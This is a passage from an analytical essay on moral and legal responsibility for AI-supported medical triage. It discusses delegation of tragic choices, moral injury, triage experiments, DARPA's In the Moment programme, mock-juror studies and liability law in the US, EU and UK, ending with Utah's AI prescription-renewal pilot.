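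Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to answer those who would say that a physician with one ventilator and two patients faces no real dilemma. They would argue that she has no duty to save both because she can't, or perhaps that one duty outweighs the other once she adds up the years of life. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. A man who believes he married on a Friday gives up the belief when he learns that the date was a Saturday. But if he chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York, he may go on wishing he had gone to New York. On Williams's view, a physician who saves one patient will likewise still feel that she failed the other.

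Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People may persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, which is comfortable but dishonest. They may accept responsibility, at the risk of guilt and of blame from those who would have chosen differently. Or they may hand the choice to someone else, who then carries the burden. Social media companies, for instance, spare their users disturbing material by paying moderators, who suffer from viewing it.

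A machine could make the choice without suffering from it. In Danaher's view, this reduces the total burden only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the result, since holding the physician responsible would return the burden to her. He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

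Di Nucci argues that whoever delegates a task is responsible for the result, so hospital managers who let a machine divide a budget are just as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself is not. For example, two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field are not responsible for where he draws the line. Danaher also denies that people should bear responsibility for the outcome of a truly tragic choice, with or without a machine.

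The arbitrator is an awkward comparison because he is a person who can hear both farmers and explain his decision. With a ventilator program, nobody has that role unless the hospital appoints someone. Danaher's reply is stronger as a defence against blame. If there were good reasons to ventilate either patient, it would be cruel to punish a physician for choosing one, whether or not she used software.

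Organisations could abuse the argument by calling an ordinary failure tragic. A hospital that bought too few ventilators to save money might blame the program that allocated them. Danaher recognises this danger and wants people to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before anyone delegates it. He suggests social insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm without making any individual liable.

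Danaher's proposal is hardest to accept on openness. Programming a machine usually forces people to state how they weigh one life against another, which could make the burden heavier. He responds that designers can build systems that combine the considerations without revealing how, and that this is sometimes preferable. In the ventilator case, the woman's family might then never learn that her age had counted against her. Hiding the rule might make others feel less troubled by it, but the family would lose the chance to challenge it.

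The argument also applies only weakly to AI decision support, because a physician still makes the decision, even if she does so by pressing "accept" beside the name of the patient who gets the ventilator. A recommendation might make the decision easier for her, but she might also feel worse for having approved a death on grounds she did not choose.

### Moral injury

Military doctors have reason to care whether software could lighten this burden, because they risk moral injury, a psychological harm that can follow from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's moral beliefs. *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives* (Umlauf, Remley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes moral injury from exhaustion and burnout, which rest and a lighter workload can relieve. Moral injury persists and can affect a person's thinking, emotions,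 behaviour, relationships and spiritual life.

Umlauf and colleagues expect a war between major powers to bring casualties at a rate not seen since the Second World War, with evacuation often delayed. Medics would repeatedly face hard triage decisions. Remote advice from experts already reduces inexperienced clinicians' stress and uncertainty, and they think AI decision support might be the next step. They call for urgent research into whether it could reduce moral injury, but do not claim to have shown that it does.

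Triage software could both help and harm the medics who use it. A medic who fears that she has misjudged a wound might be relieved if the software's assessment matches hers. But moral injury can also come from medically correct decisions. A medic who leaves a dying friend to treat two strangers may be certain that she chose correctly and still feel that she betrayed him. If she leaves him against her conscience because the software recommended it, the injury could be worse.

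Sharing the decision with other people is an older remedy. *A Research Agenda for Humanitarian Health Ethics* describes aid workers who make triage choices together to share the weight of the decision and its consequences. Several people can then explain what happened, but deciding together takes time and colleagues, which a lone medic under fire does not have.

### What the family is owed

Suppose the physician gives the ventilator to the 50-year-old and the woman dies. Her daughter may accept that the hospital could save only one of the two patients and still want to know whether somebody checked her mother's test results, whether age counted, and who decided that it should. These questions are reasonable even if nobody did anything wrong, because on Kiener's test the physician is still answerable for the death.

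*Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine for triage* reports that patients may worry about being unable to ask questions or get explanations if AI takes part in their care. An insurance fund would not meet that concern, because it could pay the daughter for her loss but could not tell her whether someone had entered her mother's oxygen level incorrectly. If someone had, the death resulted from an avoidable error rather than a tragic choice, and the family may be able to find this out only by asking.

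Danaher could reply that having to explain a death is part of the burden he wants to lift. It is a burden, but the triage officer need not bear all of it. A senior doctor who helped write the criteria could defend them to the daughter in person, and the officer would only have to report what she saw and did. Nobody would have to accept blame for the shortage. This keeps much of what is attractive in Danaher's proposal and still gives the family someone to question.

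### A simulated pandemic

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested how people experience triage decisions when software takes over more of them. It took place in the Netherlands in February 2021, when people there feared "code black", the point at which hospitals could no longer give everyone normal care. The government had prepared a protocol for that situation but never needed to use it.

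Twenty-one people without medical training played a physician sorting infected patients. They had three intensive care beds, six ward beds and unlimited places for treatment at home. In each session they sorted 16 patients, and more were severely ill than intensive care could hold. Participants first worked alone, then tried three designs in random order. In one, a software agent gave information and advice. In another, the participant assigned some patients to the agent, which returned close decisions to the participant. In the third, the agent sorted every patient itself, following instructions given beforehand.

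Van den Bosch and colleagues tried to measure meaningful human control, which they divided into three parts. They also asked about moral load, or how heavily the moral side of the decisions weighed on participants.

| Measure | How they assessed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | Participants rated their own control | No significant difference between conditions |
| Normative control | An expert judged which decisions followed the ethical guidelines | 54% overall; highest when human and agent divided the patients, next highest with advice |
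| Moral control | Comparison of decisions with the participant's stated values | No relationship in any condition |
| Moral load | Participants rated statements about their choices | Lowest when the agent decided alone |

Danaher would predict the lower moral load, but it only weakly supports his view. One of the statements participants rated was that they had to make choices they would be reluctant to make in real life. People who made no choices would naturally agree with this less. The study also measured feelings shortly after a game with invented patients, which are very different from moral injury after a war.

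The autonomous design brought relief, but it followed the guidelines less often than the other two designs and left fewer simulated patients alive. Participants also liked it least. Yet they did not report significantly less control with it, so a hospital could not have learned from their ratings that control had weakened. The drone supervisors in Faas and colleagues' experiment were similarly slow to notice what they had lost.

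The 54% figure needs careful interpretation because the expert, an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience, judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free. Once the three intensive care beds were full, participants could not give the next severely ill patient the recommended care. Some may also have deliberately broken the guidelines by sending a severely ill but fit patient to a ward to keep a bed for someone sicker. The comparison with working alone is also uncertain, because everyone worked alone first and may have improved with practice.

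### Matching software to an officer's priorities

DARPA's In the Moment programme takes the autonomous design further by trying to make software decide as a particular trusted person would. Its manager, Matt Turek, told DARPA (2023) that the attributes to match might include how a person responds to time pressure and which values they use to prioritise care. The programme aims to express the match as a numerical alignment score. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek explains that the programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the system. Its hypothesis, according to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), is that in high-stakes fields where experts disagree, people will delegate more readily to software that can match them.

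HSToday reported that the plan was to begin with small military units and move on to mass casualties. Kitware, a software company with an $11.5 million contract, built some of the decision-makers from large language models. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* states that matching raised people's trust and willingness to delegate in triage, though the company has an obvious interest in that result. The same page says the second phase, which began in April 2025, aims for "human-off-the-loop" delegation. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) states that a human must always be able to override the system. A medic who is not following the decisions could switch the system off, but she could hardly correct a particular decision in time.

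Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) joined DARPA in trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and Brize Norton in Oxfordshire in October 2025. Dstl expects that greater confidence in delegating could let medics sort and treat larger groups more quickly, guided by an experienced medic's principles. Langford reports in the UK Defence Journal that researchers first assessed how participants balanced aims such as saving the most lives, preserving quality of life and favouring people by role or affiliation. They then set an AI "lead medic" either to share those priorities or to depart from them, and asked participants whether they would delegate to it. Participants learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI.

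Langford reported that analysis was still under way. Keeping the AI secret separates the effect of shared priorities from people's opinions of machines, but it also means that the trials cannot show directly whether a medic would delegate to something she knew was software. Willingness to delegate measures trust, which can be misplaced. For example, an officer who unfairly favours her own unit may be especially ready to trust a system that does the same.

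### Who answers for recorded preferences

Suppose an army captain records her triage priorities in an AI system. Three months later, while she is operating on someone else, the system applies them and classifies a man she has never seen as expectant. If she understood what she was agreeing to, she is responsible for the priorities and for letting the system use them, much as a doctor is responsible for a standing order that nurses carry out overnight. Zeiser's worry about values the user has not endorsed seems not to apply, because the values are hers.

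That depends on the record being accurate. In the Dutch experiment, participants answered questions about whether age, gender, marital status and profession should matter, and the researchers built each person's answers into that person's agent. The answers were unrelated to the decisions participants made, even when they worked alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that direct questions did not make people think deeply enough. The measure of agreement may also have been poor, since it found no match even for the autonomous agent, which had the answers built in. Either way, a questionnaire is a doubtful basis for holding the captain responsible for a death.

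Even if her preferences are recorded accurately, they could make a patient's care depend on sex or marital status. The Dutch agents scored patients from 1 to 3 for severity, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness and social factors. In one worked example, a single male librarian, aged 28, with moderate symptoms and low fitness, scored 1.2 under the preferences of a participant who favoured older people, women, married people and health workers. Anyone who scored below 2 was sent home. If the participant had instead favoured men and single people, the librarian would have scored 2.0, enough for a ward bed if one was free.

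Nobody could justify that difference to the librarian's family. The system would be applying the officer's values accurately, but her views on marriage should not decide who gets a bed. The tracking condition therefore requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, and in triage the published criteria should largely settle which reasons are relevant. An officer's judgement matters where the criteria give no answer, for example in deciding how long to hold a bed for someone who may arrive in worse condition. A commander who lets software apply the officer's preferences outside such cases is responsible for doing so, even if the officer is also to blame for holding them.

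The case changes again if other people use the captain's profile, as Dstl's reference to an experienced medic's principles suggests they might. Ten inexperienced medics would then apply her priorities to hundreds of casualties. Their decisions would be more consistent, but any flaw in her judgement would affect them all. She might not know that they were using her profile in a kind of battle she had not anticipated. Responsibility for that use would lie mainly with whoever authorised it, but each medic would still have to act on what they could see.

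### Evidence from emergency staff

Nobody has yet shown how these arrangements work in practice. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine for triage* found no prospective clinical study of AI triage among the papers it reviewed in 2025. Two studies from 2026 collected staff views, one using hypothetical cases and the other after staff had used a real system for months.

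*AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 68 clinicians in Germany each read one of three written cases. In the triage case, read by 21 of them, a team had to decide quickly while clinicians and the AI disagreed. These 21 rated responsibility at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 4.36 in the intensive care case and 4.45 in the cancer case. The differences were not statistically significant, so the study provides no evidence that clinicians think urgency reduces their responsibility. But it could have detected only large differences, and answers to the three responsibility questions were not very consistent with one another. Clinicians in the triage case also tended to reject putting trust in the AI ahead of an explanation (2.48 out of 5).

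The other study is closer to daily work. In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals who had all used the same AI triage system for at least three months. The system recommended one of four urgency levels, but the nurse could override it and made the final decision. Physicians did not routinely take part in initial triage.

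Nurses had a more favourable attitude to the system if they felt able to question it, override it or report a problem without being blamed (a standardised association of 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.51). They also viewed it more favourably if they found its reasons understandable or thought it suited their work. Worry about errors and legal responsibility seemed to make nurses who liked the system slightly less willing to use it, but the confidence interval for this effect included zero.

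Jiang and colleagues surveyed the nurses only once, so those who already liked the system may have judged their departments more kindly. They also did not measure how often nurses overrode the system or whether they were right to. The survey therefore cannot show that freedom from blame improves triage, though it does show that nurses with the same formal authority can differ in how safe they feel using it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals set out when they expect nurses to accept, question or override a recommendation. A nurse who knows this before a crowded shift has a fairer chance of meeting the responsibility her hospital has given her.

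## Who is liable in law when an AI-supported decision harms a patient

If the missed patient's family sues, a court will decide who, if anyone, must pay. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, and none settles how to divide liability among clinicians, hospitals and developers. For now, judges and juries mostly apply older rules about careless treatment and faulty products.

### Negligence and the missed patient

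Medical liability usually depends on fault, as Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto explain in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (2025). In Britain and the United States, the usual claim is negligence. The family has to prove that someone owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm.

The duty of care is easy to prove, because a hospital and its nurses owe it to anyone they accept as a patient. They breach it if they fall below the standard of care. Expert witnesses would tell the court what a reasonably competent triage nurse would have done with two minutes and a low-risk rating on the screen. The nurse probably breached her duty if she left a grey and breathless patient in the queue, but probably did not if he looked like the 855 patients whom the tool correctly rated as low risk.

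A claim can fail even when the nurse was careless, because the family usually has to prove causation, meaning that the patient would more likely than not have avoided the harm with proper care. Suppose 40% of people with his illness survive if a doctor sees them at once, and 25% survive if they wait an hour. He would probably have died either way, so a claim for his death could fail. Some US states relax this rule and allow compensation for the lost chance of survival, here 15 percentage points.

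The patient must also have suffered an injury. If a second nurse had noticed him five minutes later and he had recovered fully, he would have had nothing to claim for, even though the first nurse was just as careless.

AI makes causation harder to prove. To win against the developer, the family would have to show that the wrong rating made a difference. If the nurse testifies that she would have sent him to the waiting room anyway because his pulse was normal, the tool's error may not have caused the harm.

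### Following or rejecting the advice

A nurse can follow or reject the advice, and the advice can turn out to be right or wrong. The patient is critically ill in all four cases in the table.

| | The tool rightly flags him | The tool wrongly rates him as low risk |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the advice | A doctor sees him at once, and there is usually no claim | He waits and deteriorates; she is liable if a competent nurse would have seen that he was ill |
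| She rejects the advice | He waits and deteriorates; she is liable if a competent nurse would have acted on the flag | She moves him up the queue, and there is usually no claim |

Liability does not depend only on whether the advice was right. Most of the tool's flags are false alarms, so a nurse who rejects one after a careful examination may have acted reasonably even if the patient turns out to be ill. A nurse who follows good advice without looking at the patient has been careless, but nobody is likely to sue her.

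Clinicians also have a legal reason to prefer standard treatment. Suppose software recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. If the doctor gives it and the patient is injured, the patient's lawyer will point out that she departed from normal practice. If she gives the usual dose and the patient dies, she has a good defence, even if the higher dose would have saved him. The law could therefore discourage doctors from following the advice that adds most to what they already know. This incentive may change if a tool becomes part of normal practice, because a doctor who ignores it might then fall below the standard of care.

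### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

An experiment that Alexander Stremitzer and colleagues reported in 2021 suggests that jurors may be more tolerant of AI than this reasoning implies. According to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios in which AI advised a doctor on a drug dose. The recommended dose was either standard or unusual, the doctor either accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed in every scenario. Participants then rated whether most physicians, or a reasonable physician, could have made the same decision (Medical Xpress, 2021).

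Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting standard advice from an AI than for rejecting it. Rejecting unusual advice gave doctors no similar protection. So these participants considered standard practice but also gave some weight to the AI's recommendation.

Doctors face a larger risk when the AI notices something they miss. For a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with two invented lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the other an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions that differed in what they were told about AI, including one that didn't mention it (Medicine@Brown, 2025).

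*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged an abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung-cancer case. Participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had missed the abnormality too. They were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they learned the system's error rate.

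That last result would matter to a nurse who had rejected a correct flag. A jury that hears only that the tool flagged a dying man may think her reckless. If it also hears that 95 of the tool's 135 flags are false alarms, her decision looks more reasonable. She could make this argument only if the hospital or developer had measured the error rate and her lawyer could obtain it.

The order in which a doctor and an AI examine a scan also affects the verdict. In a study that Bernstein, Michael Bruno, Brian Sheppard and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, nearly 300 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). One group heard that the radiologist had read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and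 the other heard that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, according to Penn State Health News's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

Participants did not judge the radiologist more harshly for reading the scan twice and missing the bleed both times, probably because they took the extra reading as a sign of care. A second reading also gives the doctor a chance to form an independent opinion, as Kempt and Nagel recommend, though a triage nurse would seldom have time to protect herself this way.

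These experiments are better evidence of how people react to AI than of who would win a real case. Actual jurors hear witnesses from both sides and a judge's instructions, and parties settle many claims before a jury hears them. None of the three experiments involved a nurse or an emergency department. But even expecting harsh verdicts can change how clinicians treat patients. Bernstein fears that doctors will order unnecessary scans to avoid being caught disagreeing with an AI.

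### Hospitals and the clinician as the easier target

Under vicarious liability, an employer is usually liable for the negligence of its staff even if its managers did nothing wrong. A family with a good claim against the nurse can therefore normally collect from the hospital. Collecting from the hospital is less certain when the claim is against a doctor it does not employ, as is common in the United States, and these doctors often need their own insurance.

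A hospital can also be liable for its own carelessness. If the triage tool got worse after a change in record-keeping, the family could argue that a competent hospital would have noticed. The two-minute limit, the missing rechecks and the monthly report that discouraged overrides could support the same claim.

Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that introduces a highly accurate decision-support system and reduces its doctors to "controllers" who only review the output. Because reviewing seems quick, the clinic gives them more patients, and they begin to accept whatever the system recommends. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that these doctors may bear part of the blame for a workflow the clinic designed.

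Where several parties are liable for the same harm, some legal systems let the claimant collect the full damages from any of them. If a court awarded £500,000 and assigned 60% to the hospital and 40% to the developer, the claimant could recover everything from the hospital, which would then have to pursue the developer for £200,000. The rule protects the claimant if the developer goes bankrupt, but it can leave the defendant that is easiest to collect from paying more than its share.

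The clinician is often the easiest to sue. The patient's record shows who made the decision, and other clinicians can testify about what the clinician should have noticed. A claim against the hospital may require staffing records and internal emails. To prove that the developer's model was faulty, the family may need test data that only the developer holds and an expert to interpret them. These practical differences add to the risk that clinicians become liability sinks.

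Public attitudes may reinforce the problem. Johns Hopkins researchers, whose 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum* Bettelheim also cites, found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to a belief that whoever operates a technology controls how it is used. A nurse working through a crowded queue may have less control than that belief assumes.

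### What courts have decided

The closest decided case concerns screening software that used fixed rules, not machine learning. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (published by Justia), the Supreme Court of Alabama considered the death of Josh Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect. In 2015 Josh had tests at a clinic that licensed HeartWise's screening program. Clinic staff took the measurements, and HeartWise's staff entered them into its software, which rated his heart ultrasound as normal.

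According to his mother, a nurse practitioner then told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an undetected heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Josh died.

In 2023 the court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. Under the licence, the clinic kept the final decision about patient care, and the court held that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The widow's own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for using a program meant for people in their fifties on a man of 29.

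The court let two other parts of the case continue without deciding that anyone was liable. HeartWise's brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and the court revived a fraud claim against the company because there was evidence that Josh had relied on its statements. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds.

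The ruling was narrower than Bettelheim suggests in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026), which reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's rules, but the widow had not alleged a mistake in either. A family that could prove a fault in a triage model might therefore succeed where she failed. The licence also did not protect the company from the claim about its advertising.

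In other lawsuits, the parties are still gathering evidence. Asharq Al-Awsat reports in *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة* that two US patients had strokes after sinus operations in which surgeons used TruDi, a navigation system to which Acclarent had added AI. One patient claims that the system misreported the position of the surgeon's instruments. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner says there is no evidence linking the AI to the injuries. In September 2026 a Texas appeals court refused Acclarent's request concerning blacked-out parts of documents in the litigation, but did not decide whether the system had caused any injury.

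A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of care a patient should need after leaving hospital. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes internal documents that set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. In March 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a federal court ordered the company to hand over some documents but did not decide whether the allegations were true. The case is about paying for care rather than treating patients, so it will not settle a nurse's liability, but it may show how a court views staff whose employer penalises them for departing from an algorithm.

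### Rules in the United States

State law governs most malpractice claims. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says in Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026) that healthcare providers remain the liable party in most states when they use an AI tool. Some states have added duties for clinicians. Texas, for example, lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis but requires them to review the records it creates.

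Federal rules affect which tools reach clinicians and how hospitals use them. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it currently interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

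A triage tool that shows only "low risk" would probably not qualify, because the nurse cannot see the basis for the rating. Her two-minute limit is also a problem because JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

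The exemption from FDA device regulation for software designed for clinicians to check could weaken a clinician's legal position, because a patient's lawyer can ask why she did not check it. But the FDA does not decide malpractice claims, and a court could still find that nobody in her position had time to check it.

Under a 2024 US health department rule, hospitals that receive federal money must also make reasonable efforts to find out whether their patient care decision support tools use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. A hospital is better placed to do this than a doctor who sees one patient at a time.

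In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI tool they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, the Association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If an organisation requires clinicians to use a tool, the Association would hold that organisation or the vendor responsible for harmful errors.

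Shielding clinicians from liability when they use AI as intended would help a nurse who cannot remove a rating from her screen. But if lawmakers define intended use broadly, the shield could also protect a doctor who follows a recommendation despite obvious warning signs. Protecting only clinicians who took reasonable care would be safer, although good negligence law should already do that.

### Rules in the European Union

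The EU's AI Act sets safety duties but does not determine who compensates a harmed patient. Annex III lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the systems perform.

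A nurse with two minutes and no information about the tool's weaknesses has authority but little training or support. If Article 26 applied, the family could use the hospital's failure to provide them as evidence of poor care. But the 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Giorgetti and colleagues add that Article 14 gives little detail on how to make oversight effective. They fear it could become a hollow requirement that mainly identifies someone to hold accountable.

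The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives patients a different basis for a claim by treating software, including AI, as a product and making manufacturers liable for harm from defects regardless of fault. The family would have to prove only that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

A wrong rating does not by itself make the triage tool defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect a triage tool to catch every critically ill patient. Missing one in five might be acceptable if nurses alone miss more and the developer states the figure clearly. The family would have a stronger case if the developer knew that the tool often missed patients on beta blockers and didn't warn anyone.

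The Directive also makes such facts easier to prove. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

Germany's version gives courts considerable power to examine a black box. If a developer disobeys a disclosure order, the court presumes that its product was defective. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), courts can also order suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence, and can appoint an expert to examine source code or training data without immediately showing either to the other side. The family might then learn about the beta blockers, which one would not expect from Lang and colleagues'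 account of the explanatory gap, but it would still not learn exactly how the model calculated one patient's rating.

The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, so a tool that a hospital installed earlier generally remains under the old law. EU countries had to pass their own legislation by that date, but in late summer Reed Smith counted only three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Patients generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so those in countries that missed the deadline may have to wait for national law.

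Countries may also treat unforeseeable harm differently. The Directive gives manufacturers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when they released the product. Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany mostly keeps it. A patient harmed by the kind of unpredictable learning machine Matthias describes could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany, even though the developer would be blameless in both countries.

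### The position in the United Kingdom

English courts ask whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted as the clinician did and whether that practice has a logical basis. This test gives little guidance on a new tool until professionals have formed a view of how to use it. NHS organisations usually pay damages for the negligence of their staff, so a nurse is unlikely to pay them personally.

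The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it is unclear whether it covers software supplied without a physical product. Northern Ireland, unlike the rest of the UK, has to implement the new EU product liability directive, as CMS notes in *Transposition Time*. A patient harmed by the same software could therefore have a clearer claim against its developer in Belfast than in Birmingham.

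### Utah's pilot without a deciding clinician

All of these rules assume that a clinician made the decision. In January 2026, Utah approved a pilot meant to remove the clinician from some prescription renewals. It allows an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system may not start new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs.

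Under the plan Doctronic described to Fortune (2026), doctors review the first 250 prescription renewals in each medication category. The AI then renews prescriptions on its own, and doctors check a random 10% of later cases. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk" if patients have problems, whether or not the AI caused them.

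In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that this was still the case in May, when Doctronic published its first five months of results. At this early stage, the system was therefore decision support, and a doctor who approved a dangerous renewal could face an ordinary negligence claim.

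The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and doctors would reject or question about 65 of them. If the AI had acted alone, those prescriptions would have been renewed. The disagreements were not necessarily dangerous. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". But the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

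If the AI eventually renews a drug that harms someone, the insurance gives the patient an obvious source of compensation, and no doctor has to take on liability for a decision she never saw. A company that pays for mistakes also has a financial reason to prevent them. Doctronic could explain how it tested the system and why it trusted it, but nobody could describe what they had noticed about this patient, because no person had considered the prescription.

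### Liability without blame

Under vicarious liability and product liability, a court can order a party that did nothing wrong to pay compensation. A hospital may have to compensate a patient for a nurse's carelessness even if it selected, trained and supervised her well. A developer may have to pay for a defect that careful testing missed. Lawmakers can justify these rules without blaming the hospital or developer, because both benefit from the activity, can insure against its risks and can bear the loss better than the patient can.

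Negligence is closer to blame, but a clinician can be negligent without deserving much blame. Courts usually hold a newly qualified nurse to the standard of a competent one in the same post. If she does her best on her first night shift but misses a sign that most triage nurses would notice, she may be negligent even though her inexperience largely excuses her. The manager who left her alone with the AI tool may deserve more criticism than she does.

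A clinician can also be to blame without being liable. A nurse who ignores an obviously breathless man is just as much to blame if he recovers by luck or would have died anyway, but she will probably owe no compensation in either case. A statute that shielded clinicians from lawsuits over AI would not make her conduct any better. Defenders of full clinician responsibility therefore cannot prove their view by showing that a court would hold the nurse liable, and those who see a responsibility gap cannot prove theirs by showing that no defendant has to pay.

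Compensation may also leave the family's questions unanswered. A hospital can often settle a claim without admitting fault, and the agreement may forbid both sides from discussing it.
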